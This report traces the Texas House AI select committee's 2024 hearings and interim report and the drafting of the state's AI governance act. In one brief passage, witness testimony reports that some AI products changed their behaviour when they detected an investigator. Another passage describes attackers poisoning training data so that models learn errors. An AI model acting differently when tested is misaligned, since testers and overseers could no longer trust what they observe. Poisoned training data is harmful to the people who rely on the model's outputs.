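# The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies and the Texas AI law

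## The committee, its assignment and the Texas bodies already working on AI

The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies was a temporary committee of five state representatives. Dade Phelan, then Speaker of the House, created it in April 2024 to study artificial intelligence (AI) and recommend legislation. Its chairman, Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, later wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which the Legislature passed in 2025 as House Bill (HB) 149. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

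Even with that order of events, it is far from obvious how much of the law came from the committee. Capriglione also held separate talks with companies and advocacy groups, industry objected to his early versions, and Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws as the bill neared passage. Two other Texas bodies were also studying AI in 2024, and Capriglione co-chaired one of them. The first things to establish are what Phelan asked the committee to do and what others were already doing.

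### A legislature that meets every other year

The Texas Legislature has a House of 150 members and a Senate of 31. Its regular session starts in January of each odd-numbered year and lasts at most 140 days. Between regular sessions, during the interim, committees study issues for the next one. The governor can call special sessions, but only on subjects the governor chooses.

The 2023 session ended about six months after the release of ChatGPT. When Phelan announced the committee, the National Law Review noted that the next session would begin on January 14, 2025. Anything a committee proposed in the spring of 2024 had to wait at least eight months for a vote.

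The Speaker creates a select committee to study a single subject. The House's rules give him this power, and Phelan cited Rule 1, Section 16(b) when he set up a different committee in his proclamation *Creation of House Select Committee on Educational Opportunity and Enrichment*. A committee with a study assignment hears witnesses and reports to the House. It cannot pass a law, and the House can ignore its advice. Any member can also file a bill that no committee recommended, so a chairman's later bill is, by itself, weak evidence of what his committee wanted.

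### The proclamation of April 2, 2024

The committee set out its assignment at the start of its *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024). Phelan's proclamation, dated April 2, 2024, called for a comprehensive review of advances in AI and emerging technologies and of their economic, ethical and societal implications. It had four charges:

1. Examine the current state of these technologies and how public and private actors use them.
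2. Determine their effect on various sectors of society, including employment, health care, homeland and national security, and transportation.
3. Identify the policy considerations necessary for responsible deployment in Texas, by public and private actors alike.
4. Formulate recommendations for legislative, policy, regulatory and remedial action.

Phelan gave his reasons in the announcement carried in NE Newsroom's *Walle appointed to important A.I. Select Committee*. He cited the spread of AI through government agencies, transportation, health care and personal use, as well as concerns about data privacy and cybersecurity. He proposed no specific rule.

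The first report was due on May 16, 44 days after the proclamation and 17 days after the committee's opening hearing on April 29. That was very little time for the fourth charge, and the committee passed along witnesses' recommendations in that report without endorsing them. It could submit more reports as needed and said that it intended to.

Phelan appointed three Republicans (Capriglione, Jeff Leach and Angelia Orr) and two Democrats (Oscar Longoria and Armando Walle). Texas Policy Research, a state policy group, lists their parties and home towns.

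Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, became chairman with experience in technology law. The National Law Review described him as the member who had led the House on technology issues. In 2019 he carried HB 4390, which tightened the rules on reporting data breaches and set up a council to study privacy law. In 2023 he carried HB 4, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which lets Texans see, correct and delete personal data that companies hold about them. Only the attorney general can sue under that act, and a company first gets 30 days to fix the violation. He later returned to both features in his AI bills. He had also begun working on AI before Phelan created the committee. On October 31, 2023, he hosted a series of panel discussions on AI at the Capitol, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

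### The AI Advisory Council

Capriglione's first AI law also dates from the 2023 session. He and Sen. Tan Parker, a fellow Republican, wrote HB 2060, which created a temporary AI Advisory Council to study how state agencies use AI. (The Texas AI Council is a separate body that HB 149 created two years later. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code, Chapter 554* sets out its duties.) HB 2060 passed the House 137 to 10 and the Senate 30 to 1, according to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060*.

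Undark (2024), an online science magazine, cited a 2022 report that more than a third of Texas agencies already used some form of AI. It also noted that the new council would monitor what the state was doing but would not write final policy.

The council had seven unpaid seats. The Speaker and the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, each appointed one legislator, and those two served as co-chairs. The head of the Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, held a third seat. The governor appointed the other four members: an academic specializing in ethics, another specializing in AI, an expert on police use of AI, and an expert in constitutional and legal rights.

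Phelan picked Capriglione and Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick picked Parker, so the bill's two authors ran the council it created. DeShong lists the other members in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council*. Amanda Crawford represented DIR. The governor's four appointees were Mark Stone, chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System; Angela Wilkins, who directed a computing research institute at Rice University; Dean Teffer, chief technology officer of a cybersecurity company; and John Bash, a former U.S. attorney in private practice. None of the four held a post in ethics, although the law reserved a seat for an ethics specialist.

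The council's raw material was a set of inventories. By July 1, 2024, every agency in the executive and legislative branches that spent state money had to list each "automated decision system" that it was developing, using or buying. The term covers any algorithm that uses data analysis to make or support a government decision. The law separates systems that decide without a human from systems that only inform a human's decision, and agencies had to state which kind each one was. They also had to describe:

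- the vendor, the data going in, and how the agency stored it;
- what the system could foreseeably do beyond its intended purpose;
- whether an independent party had tested it, whether it had a known bias, or whether nobody had tested it for bias;
- its costs and savings, including any free products from vendors.

This list is demanding, but it did not cover courts or local governments. It probably also excluded tools that neither make nor support a decision, such as translation software, no matter how much AI they use.

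The council also questioned agencies directly in March, May and June 2024, according to Industry Insider's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*. Its report to the Legislature, due by December 1, had to cover its findings, the effect of government AI on residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and policies to protect residents from unfair discrimination. The council also had to assess whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI. It ceased to exist on January 1, 2025, thirteen days before the start of the session in which legislators could act on its advice.

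### From the council's report to the laws of 2025

*Future of AI in Texas*, from the newsletter of the nonpartisan policy organization Texas 2036, summarizes the council's report. According to this summary, the council recommended that all agencies audit their AI systems every year for bias and misuse. The council also recommended training public employees in AI ethics, data privacy and bias, and documenting risk assessments for systems in sensitive areas.

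All three recommendations concern government. None would put a duty on a private company that uses AI to screen job applicants or price insurance, and the council had no reason under HB 2060 to propose one. The council's work is therefore relevant mostly to a group of 2025 laws on the state's own use of AI, which passed alongside TRAIGA.

The closest match is Senate Bill (SB) 1964. Parker wrote it and Capriglione, his former co-chair on the council, carried it in the House, as the substitute text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* shows. A second law, HB 3512, also by Capriglione, requires AI training for public employees. The table compares these laws with the council's work and with a December 2024 report by the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce.

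| Measure | AI Advisory Council | Senate committee | 2025 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of ethics for government AI | Had to assess the need for one | Recommended one for state agencies | SB 1964: DIR writes it, agencies and local governments adopt it |
| Regular accounting of agencies' systems | One inventory in 2024; recommended annual audits | Report from each agency every two years | SB 1964: agencies list and evaluate their AI systems in their technology reviews for DIR |
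| Staff training | Recommended | Not among its recommendations | HB 3512, plus training materials under SB 1964 |
| Assessment of high-stakes systems | Recommended | Bias audits in critical sectors | SB 1964: the agency or its vendor assesses risks, in confidence |
| Notice to the public | Not in Texas 2036's summary | Recommended | SB 1964: standard notice on public-facing systems |

The overlap is considerable, but the official papers do not credit the council. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 1964* (2025) states, in its statement of intent, that existing law does too little about transparency, accountability and individual rights when governments use AI. It names the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST, as the model for the bill's standards. Parker named the same model when he announced the bill, in the Office of Senator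 Tan Parker's *Senator Tan Parker Introduces Legislation to Promote the Innovation, Efficiency, and Ethical* (2025), and said that following it would avoid a national patchwork of rules. On the table's evidence, SB 1964 draws about as much on the Senate committee's list as on the council's. The council was still probably the greater influence, because the two legislators who wrote the bill had spent a year running its study of government AI, and it would be odd if they had set that study aside.

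SB 1964 also goes well beyond the council's three recommendations. If a vendor breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem after two 30-day notices, the agency may void the contract, and the state can bar repeat offenders from further contracts. However, the risk assessments are exempt from public records requests, so the law provides less openness than the word "audit" suggests.

The case for HB 3512 is weaker. The training requirement fits the council's advice, but the background section of the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis H.B. 3512* relies on press coverage for its claim that more than a third of agencies were using AI. That matches the figure Undark traced to 2022. The case for the bill still rested on this older number in 2025, although the state had the agencies' own inventories by then.

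A third law, HB 2818, has the weakest link to the recommendations that Texas 2036 listed. It set up an AI division inside DIR to help agencies adopt the technology, according to Texas 2036's *Strengthening Texas’ Digital Infrastructure* (2025). The aim, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis, is to modernize old computer systems faster and more cheaply, which is not one of those recommendations.

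DIR has begun carrying out SB 1964 and HB 3512. Its board adopted the code of ethics and minimum standards in February 2026. By early May, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*, DIR had certified 57 AI training programs and turned down 21. Every agency had completed the 2026 technology review, which included questions about AI for the first time.

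### The Senate's parallel study

The Senate had no select committee on AI. Patrick instead gave the subject to the standing Committee on Business and Commerce as one of nine interim assignments, most of them about electricity. His charge was more pointed than Phelan's. According to the committee's *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024), the committee had to recommend "a responsible regulatory framework for AI development", including consumer protections and compliance processes. It also had to propose protections for the music, film, radio and television industries and monitor the AI Advisory Council's findings.

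By 2024, the work was roughly divided among three bodies. The council looked at state agencies, the House select committee surveyed society as a whole, and the Senate Business and Commerce Committee sought a regulatory framework. Capriglione was the only member of the House committee who also sat on the council. Parker, his co-chair on the council, did not sit on the Senate committee, so it had no member in common with the council.

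The timing limited how much the three bodies could learn from one another. The select committee's first report was due six weeks before the agencies' inventories, so it could not draw on the council's main evidence. The Senate committee was better placed because DIR reported on its work with the council at the committee's August 27, 2024, hearing. The Texas Workforce Commission described a chatbot that answers questions about unemployment benefits. The insurance commissioner testified that 70 percent of insurers were exploring AI for homeowners' coverage, and senators warned against models that discriminate unfairly in pricing. Zeke Silva, a radiologist who spoke for the Texas Medical Association, asked that physicians' training and experience be used to validate AI suggestions, as West reported in *Texas Senate Committee Evaluates Potential AI Legislation*.

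Unlike the select committee in its first report, the senators endorsed a list of measures, several of which would bind private business. They called for bias audits of all algorithms used in critical sectors such as health care, financial services, employment and insurance, with the results made public. They also recommended that people affected by an AI-driven decision be able to appeal it and have a human review it. Finally, they wanted the law to define the roles of developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them, so that courts can tell who is liable for harm.

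This is close to the approach of HB 1709, the first filed version of TRAIGA, but the bill is unlikely to have come from the Senate's list. The Senate committee dated its report December 20, 2024, the month Capriglione filed the bill, and he had been circulating a draft since the fall. The list and the bill more likely share a common model. The Senate report describes Colorado's AI law, passed in May 2024, as the first comprehensive state AI law, with an emphasis on risk management and algorithmic discrimination.

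## The 2024 hearings and the interim report

The select committee held two hearings in 2024, on April 29 and October 1, each lasting a little over five hours. In April the members wanted a general introduction to AI and heard twelve witnesses on six topics. In October they turned to particular industries. They wrote a report on the April hearing but apparently not on the October one.

Capriglione opened the April hearing with opening statements written by an AI tool and read in cloned voices of the members, according to KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing*. His colleagues had not expected the demonstration.

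### Training data, abuse images and elections

Matthew Lease, who teaches information and computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, gave background on AI. He sorted AI systems by how much they leave users to decide. A weather forecast leaves the decision to people, a shopping site nudges them, and a spam filter acts without the user's approval. He traced much of AI's bias to training data, since models pick up the data's slant and the people who label the data add their own judgments. Rural areas with poor internet access may barely appear in the data. His recommendations that bear on law were that developers disclose the data they train on and that people review AI output used in critical decisions.

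On the security panel, Lt. Gen. Richard Coffman of the Army argued that military AI, which is mostly a federal matter, should never be fully autonomous. Lt. Steven Stone of the Texas Department of Public Safety described a gap in state law. The child pornography statute already mentioned AI, but it covered a computer-made image only if it showed a recognizable, actual child and was made using a real picture of that child. Prosecutors therefore had no case when an image generator invented the child. Stone wanted the charge to depend on what the image shows, not on whether a victim can be identified. He also warned that scammers can imitate a relative in distress using only a few words of that relative's speech.

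Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, was cautious about AI's effect on elections. Most people see few political deepfakes, and he worried at least as much about overreaction. He said people are getting better at spotting false information but worse at recognizing true information, which makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. He still recommended banning deepfakes in candidates' advertising and labeling political content made with AI. Samuel Derheimer of Hart InterCivic, a maker of voting systems, said Texas voting machines do not use AI and cannot connect to the internet.

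Andrew Cates, a lawyer who works on campaigns and lobbying, had a recent example of the problem in a mailer that a political action committee had sent out days earlier. It showed a doctored picture of Phelan hugging Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the U.S. House. As The Texas Tribune reported, a 2019 Texas law, SB 751, banned deceptive political deepfakes only if they were videos and only within 30 days of an election. The mailer used still images and went out just before that window. Cates wanted the law to cover photos, audio and text as well. He also wanted to raise the offense from a misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail, to a felony, with two to ten years in prison, because political groups fear felonies and may not know about misdemeanors. Capriglione seemed receptive and pointed out that a video is only a lot of images played quickly.

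Cates also asked whether a law about what a "person" produces applies to purely AI-made work, since courts and the Copyright Office had held that such work has no human author. This worry looks weak, because authorship in copyright is different from responsibility for an act, but a legislature can remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the law.

Cates was probably not one of the invited experts. According to the minutes (Texas House of Representatives, 2024), the committee took public testimony on elections at the end of the day, which is when the Tribune reports that he spoke. The public otherwise had little part in the hearing. The *Compilation of Public Comments* (Texas House of Representatives, 2024) contains three written comments. It also lists the ethics of AI as a topic, though the committee held no panel on it.

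### Cheap deception and corrupted data

Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, showed the members how easy AI had made deception. He gave ChatGPT the contents of Capriglione's LinkedIn page and got a phishing email tailored to the chairman's work. A few words were enough to generate a fake news article in the style of a popular website. Other tools could make fake photographs of a person from one headshot or clone a voice from a YouTube video.

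He argued that scammers run something like a small business, so anything that raises their costs will reduce the number of scams, even if a determined person can get around it. His example was watermarks on AI images, which people can remove, but only by spending time and money. He also thought distributors, such as social media platforms, should label AI content.

Hansen used similar reasoning about AI companies. He said they know how to make their products safer, but a company that slows down to do so loses customers to a rival that doesn't. He called this a "race to the bottom" and claimed that many technology companies would welcome rules that slowed all of them at once. That claim seems at odds with what the industry's witness asked for later that day.

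When the members asked about laws against malicious AI content, Hansen doubted that malice would be easy to prove. Unlike Cates, he preferred civil suits to criminal penalties. His doubt about proof remains relevant because HB 149 makes liability depend largely on intent.

Drew Hamilton, who directs the cybersecurity center at Texas A&M University, was concerned that attackers could corrupt training data. An attacker can add false records or alter correct ones, and the model learns the errors when its developer retrains it. In precision agriculture, he said, corrupted environmental data could lead farmers to make bad decisions. The same risk applies to power grids and refineries.

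Hamilton's other illustration is less convincing. He had asked ChatGPT about the intersection of AI and cybersecurity and kept getting answers about climate change, which the committee's interim report calls an example of poisoned data. A chatbot can go off topic for many reasons, and nothing in the anecdote shows that someone tampered with the data. His advice to limit the resale of consumer data and watch how companies collect it does not depend on the anecdote.

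### The industry and its critics

The committee invited an industry group and three advocacy groups to the last panel. Renzo Soto spoke for TechNet, a network of technology executives. He wanted legal restrictions only for specific high-risk uses, and he thought existing law could already be used against many bad actors. He preferred a single national framework set by Congress or, failing that, compatible state rules.

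Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wanted considerably more. Companies should have to:

- tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI makes a significant decision about them;
- audit their systems for bias, possibly in public;
- let people opt out of automated decisions and appeal them, as they can already dispute a credit report.

He also asked Texas to protect outside testers. Some companies had changed how their products behaved when they detected an investigator, and he wanted deceptive-practice law to treat that as deception. Matthew Scherer, who works on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the members not to "fetishize innovation." He argued that AI hiring tools often reinforce bias and pick poor candidates, and that anyone turned down for a job, a mortgage or an apartment because of an AI system should get an explanation of the factors behind the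 decision.

Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital civil liberties group, warned against rushed laws and against criminalizing parody in an effort to stop deepfakes. But he also wanted stronger legal protection against opaque systems that set rents or screen job applicants, so he did not side with TechNet on the subject that mattered most to Scherer.

Soto and Brookman disagreed less than the panel's title suggests. Soto agreed that chatbots should identify themselves, and when members asked who is liable if AI causes harm, he recommended rigorous testing and independent audits for risky systems. They disagreed mainly about how many systems the law should cover and what an individual could demand from a company. TechNet offered very little on the second point, because an audit can measure a company's error rate without explaining to a rejected applicant why she was rejected.

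### The October 1 hearing

The second hearing covered transportation, health care, "licensed" and "unlicensed" industries, and recommendations for legislation. According to the October minutes (Texas House of Representatives, 2024), the three Republicans, Capriglione, Leach and Orr, answered the opening roll call. The minutes record no later arrival by either Democrat, Longoria or Walle, although the clerk had noted Leach's late arrival in April.

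The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) for that day includes no consumer or worker organizations. Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF-Austin did not return, and neither did TechNet. Business was still well represented on the list, which includes X Corp., the consulting firm Accenture, the bankers' association and the health insurers. The software industry group BSA (2024) sent written testimony asking for clear guardrails. Neither hearing had a panel on employment, though Phelan's charge named it and HB 1709 would later treat hiring as a high-risk use of AI.

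Health care has the fullest written account, the Texas Association of Health Plans' *House AI & Emerging Technologies Interim Hearing* (2024). The insurers' association also testified, so its account of its own position deserves some caution. Nicole Lusardi of the Texas Hospital Association said that small and rural hospitals could fall behind because they struggle to afford even basic technology. Grimes (2024), in *Texas Legislative Update*, a newsletter for emergency physicians, also named cost and trust as the main obstacles.

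The most useful evidence came from Caroline Chung, the chief data officer at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Her hospital had tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it inaccurate for cancer patients. Its developers had trained it on patients with normal immune systems. Another model could diagnose COVID in adults' lungs but not in children's. A single approval before sale would miss failures like these, which show up only when a hospital tests the model on its own patients. Chung also wanted hospitals to keep monitoring models because performance can change as the data change.

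Zeke Silva, the radiologist who had also spoken to the Senate committee, said he and other radiologists already run such tests. He thought liability should fall on both the physician and the technology. He then asked, apparently without getting an answer, whether a doctor who misses a diagnosis after choosing not to use an AI tool could be liable.

The sharpest disagreement was over prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment. Lusardi said insurers such as UnitedHealthcare had harmed patients by using AI in these decisions. Jamie Dudensing, the head of the insurers' association, replied that Texas law requires a physician to be involved in any denial. Capriglione asked her whether social scoring affected anyone's coverage, and she said that would be illegal.

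In its written testimony, the Texas Association of Health Plans (2024) asked the committee to exempt insurers, in effect, from any general AI law. It argued that the state's insurance department already had enough authority over AI, and that an insurer that followed the department's AI rules should count as complying with the general law. The association modeled this proposal on a clause in a Connecticut bill that never became law. It also wanted outside vendors to be held responsible for their own violations, and asked that any rule against bias allow tools that identify people at high risk of diabetes.

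West reported in *TMA Testifies to Block AI Use in Prior Auth* that Silva asked senators in 2025 to back SB 815, a bill against AI denials of prior authorization. The hospital, physician and insurer associations all appeared again before a House committee in August 2026, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2026).

Paul Watler spoke for the state's broadcasters on the licensed-industries panel. The Texas Association of Broadcasters' *TAB Outlines AI Concerns for State Lawmakers* reports that he wanted the 2019 deepfake law to cover audio and a longer period before elections. The association also suggested a state law to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies, and Watler wanted to stop large technology companies from training AI on broadcasters' work without permission or payment. The state securities regulator and a banker sat on the same panel.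 Anh Selissen of the Texas Department of Transportation was among the transportation witnesses, but the minutes give that panel's subject and not its testimony.

The session on recommendations had two listed witnesses, Ben Bhatti of the Texas AI Association and Zach Whiting of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Whiting suggested different duties for developers, deployers and users. He described how Colorado and the European Union put more requirements on high-risk AI, and said Texas should consider the European approach of banning some uses, such as social credit and behavioral manipulation.

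HB 1709 has much the same outline. As with the Senate committee's list, a shared model is a more likely explanation than Whiting's testimony being a source for the bill. The hearing shows that a conservative think tank was willing to discuss the Colorado model without rejecting it.

### A report written with AI

The committee's only known report is dated May 16, 2024, so it covers only the April hearing. Staff ran the audio from the hearing video through a transcription service, then had a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, summarize the testimony, draft a table of contents, and pull out quotations and recommendations. Human staff did research, editing and proofreading.

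Capriglione told Pluribus News, in *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*, that the deadline was short and that he wanted to show what the technology could do. The first draft was "a little clunky", and the committee's clerk spent days checking quotations and adding context. He thought the AI had caught more of the hearing than people would have, because "it never got tired".

He may be right about coverage, but the result is uneven. Quite a few of the more than 70 bullets the report lists as recommendations don't recommend anything. One of Persily's is just an observation that AI helps both good and bad actors, while Scherer has only one bullet in total.

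The report also contains factual errors. It says the Federal Election Commission outlawed political robocalls after an AI call imitated a candidate. The ruling came from the Federal Communications Commission and concerned AI voices. The report also attributes to Amazon a hiring algorithm that favored applicants named Jared who played lacrosse, but that story is about a different company's tool. Either mistake could have come from a witness or from the software, and the human check caught neither.

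The committee endorsed none of the witnesses' ideas individually, but it concluded that the full House should seriously consider "many of these initial recommendations" as it pursued a statewide AI framework and a series of single-subject bills. It did not specify which ones. The list included both Cates's felony penalties and Welch's warning against overcriminalization, so the House could hardly have followed all of it. Capriglione had already set out such a framework in slides two days before the report's date.

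Later writers have sometimes missed the distinction. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* presents a ban on political deepfakes as one of "the committee's recommendations", but the recommendation was Persily's. The same article discusses only the May 2024 report. The committee had promised further reports, but it appears never to have issued a final one, even after the October hearing. If so, it never formally carried out Phelan's fourth charge, to formulate its own recommendations.

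### What became of the single-subject ideas

Stone's request is the one most clearly reflected in the laws of 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* creates an offense for obscene visual material whose depiction "appears to be of a child", so prosecutors do not need an identifiable victim. Sen. Pete Flores, a Republican, wrote the bill. It became law on June 20, 2025, and took effect on September 1, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). A first offense is a state jail felony, and repeat offenders face heavier penalties, according to Que Onda Magazine's *Texas Law Targets AI-Generated Child Exploitation Images, Sparks Free Speech Concerns*. The material must be obscene, a limit that Stone had not proposed and that probably helps the law withstand a First Amendment challenge.

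The committee can reasonably claim some influence here. Ground News' *Texas Lawmakers Send Bills Banning Sexually Explicit AI-Generated Images of Children*, an aggregator's summary, names Capriglione as the bill's House sponsor. If that is correct, the chairman sponsored a fix that he had heard a witness request. But the problem was also known outside the hearing, since the national center that collects reports of child exploitation had received 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023.

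The proposals on political deepfakes were less successful. Phelan, no longer Speaker, filed HB 366 in the 2025 session. The bill would have required a disclosure on altered media in political advertising, in a form chosen by the Texas Ethics Commission, and made violations a misdemeanor. This was closer to Persily's labels than to the felony Cates had asked for.

Hardline conservatives objected that House Bill 366 would have the state policing speech and could send people to jail over memes, The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025) reported. Phelan amended the bill to protect people who make only superficial changes to an image. The House passed it 106 to 39 on April 29, 2025, and 102 to 40 on the final vote a day later, according to Mondaq's *Texas House Bill 366* (2025). The bill then "quietly died" in the Senate, according to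 *2025 the year Texas lawmakers tried to criminalize political memes*, from the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard. Phelan had appointed the committee, but he had also been the target of the faked mailer, so he had reason to be interested in the subject without the committee's report.

Hansen's suggestion of liability for nonconsensual deepfakes was more successful. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's review of key AI bills from that session, lists SB 441 on deepfakes and HB 3133 on removing them from social media. Another new law, HB 581, deals with artificial sexual material harmful to minors. One measure lets people sue online platforms that fail to protect minors from intimate deepfakes, according to Public Citizen's *Bills Strengthening Protections Against AI-Created Intimate Deepfakes Now Law*. The consumer group also notes that Texas had passed protections against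 such deepfakes in 2023, before the committee existed, so these laws extended existing protections.

There is little evidence linking the testimony on AI scams to later bills. The closest match in Jackson Walker's review is HB 783, on "catfishing", the use of a false identity online, although a review of key bills could easily omit a narrow fraud law. Stone had mostly asked for public education about cloned voices, which doesn't require a new crime. Whiting (2025) did use such stories in testimony on SB 20 that March, telling legislators about parents who heard what they thought was their child's voice on the phone during a fake kidnapping.

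## The first version of the Texas AI act: from a request for information to HB 1709

Capriglione started work on a general AI law before the select committee existed. On January 22, 2024, he asked interested groups for written advice on how Texas should regulate AI, with a deadline of March 15. On May 14, two days before the date of the committee's report, he showed companies and other groups the outline of a bill. His slides for that meeting, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), already contain much of HB 1709.

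The slides mention the select committee only in a list of groups then working on AI. Capriglione left government out of his framework because he expected the AI Advisory Council to supply the rules for government, but he gave the committee no comparable job.

### What the respondents wanted

The request drew 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, nonprofits and academics. According to Capriglione's summary, the respondents agreed that a law should cover only high-risk uses, meaning those that could affect people's rights or safety, and should give developers and deployers different duties. They wanted a single enforcement agency, no licensing of AI and no power for an agency to write further rules. They also opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies over violations.

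Respondents disagreed about which uses are high-risk, whether companies could check their own systems or needed outside reviewers, and who should bear the burden of compliance. The answers largely determine what a law costs and whom it protects, so respondents agreed on less than it appears. Capriglione also gave no tallies. Consumer groups later asked for private lawsuits, so "agreement" on that point probably meant most respondents, not all.

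Capriglione had several reasons for wanting one broad state law. He wrote that the federal government "cannot and will not act", and he argued that without a comprehensive Texas bill, narrower bills and city rules would create a patchwork. He also thought clear rules would attract investment, and he regretted that Texas had waited 30 years for a general privacy law. The patchwork argument has a weakness, because a Texas law could prevent conflicting rules among Texas cities while adding to the conflict among states. It is also hard to reconcile with the committee's report, which called for a series of single-subject bills alongside a general framework.

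### The May framework

Capriglione sorted AI by risk, as the European Union does in its AI Act. He proposed banning seven uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behavior or personal traits), manipulation that gets around free will, untargeted facial recognition, and reading people's emotions at work or in school. He called these risks "already defined", and most match bans in the European law. Whiting did not suggest bans on social credit and manipulation to the committee until that October, so the idea cannot have come from his testimony.

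The next group was high-risk systems, which make, or are a "controlling factor" in making, decisions about someone's access to things like credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or work. Capriglione took this list from the state's 2023 privacy act. A deployer would need a risk policy in line with NIST's framework, an impact assessment (a written review of what the system does and whom it could harm), and a notice to consumers that explained the decision or offered an appeal to a human. A developer would have to tell deployers what the system was for. Both would have to report any harm they discovered.

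Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, had separate duties. They would have to disclose whether training data was copyrighted or came from adversarial nations, and either forbid high-risk uses or meet the requirements placed on deployers.

A further tier covered models with "systemic risk", defined as those that outperform the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their developers would report themselves to the state and describe their safety measures every year. It is hard to see how anyone would have applied that threshold in 2024, and Capriglione had dropped the tier by the fall.

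Businesses got much of what they had asked for: no private lawsuits, no rulemaking, a cure period of at least 30 days and an exemption for small firms. A regulatory sandbox would let some of them test products under lighter rules. The only enforcer would be either the attorney general or a new AI commission.

### The multistate working group

Capriglione was also exchanging ideas with legislators in other states. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had started what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. It began meeting in September 2023 with more than 60 lawmakers and had more than 200 by October 2024, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank with corporate and foundation funding, convened the group. Maroney chaired the steering committee, and the Future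 of Privacy Forum (2024) listed Capriglione as a committee member.

The members hoped to agree on common definitions, because technology companies had complained about having to follow a different privacy law in each state. Maroney's AI bill failed in 2024 but became the model for Colorado's law. Capriglione signed the group's open letter, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published as *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. The signers wanted human oversight of important automated decisions and a right for consumers to know when AI makes such a decision about them. They summarized Colorado's law as requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which is also the central duty in HB 1709.

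The group became a liability for Capriglione after he filed the bill. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead* that HB 1709 came out of the group and that the forum was trying to import European technology law. Jules Polonetsky, the forum's chief executive, replied in February 2025 that the forum had played no role in the bill. He said Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, Whiting's employer. Polonetsky then withdrew the forum from the group.

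Both accounts could be largely true. Polonetsky was speaking for his own organization, and Capriglione could still have borrowed from other legislators. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* traces HB 1709 to the group's framework, and the bill's resemblance to Colorado's law supports that. The foundation's contribution is less clear. Capriglione and Whiting both spoke at a Texas Public Policy Foundation (2024) event on AI policy on November 21, which suggests a working relationship but doesn't show what, if anything, the foundation contributed to the bill.

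### From the 2024 draft to HB 1709

Capriglione had planned to circulate a draft in the summer. He released it as chairman of the Legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus on October 28, four weeks after the committee's second hearing. GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* connects the draft's contents to the request for information. Capriglione claimed input from more than 300 industry experts and others, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. He took comments until November 18 and filed HB 1709 on December 23.

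The table compares the May slides with Capriglione's 2024 draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, and with HB 1709, his *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

| Provision | May 2024 framework | 2024 draft | HB 1709 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's role in a high-risk decision | Controlling factor | Contributing factor | Substantial factor |
| Impact assessments | Required, no interval given | Every six months | Every year |
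| General-purpose models | Separate duties and a systemic-risk tier | Records of generative AI training data | Records of generative AI training data |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education | Banned without consent | No ban |
| Lawsuits by consumers | None | Over banned uses, for court orders but not damages | None |
| Power to write rules | None, except for licensing agencies | Texas AI Council | Texas AI Council |
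| Fine for an ordinary violation | Not given | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Fine for a banned use | Not given | $40,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |

Between October and December, Capriglione narrowed the bill's scope but raised the ordinary fines tenfold. He also gave the proposed council power to write rules on ethical AI development, although his respondents had opposed rulemaking and he had mostly ruled it out in his own framework.

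The change in the first row mattered most. Under the 2024 draft, a system was high-risk if the deployer meant its output to be considered, alone or with other criteria. Under HB 1709, the output also had to be likely to change the decision and had to weigh more than any other factor. For example, if a lender gives an AI score 40 percent of the weight and gives income and debts 30 percent each, the score is a substantial factor. If the lender cuts the score to 30 percent and raises income to 40, the score is no longer a substantial factor, even if it still leads to many rejections.

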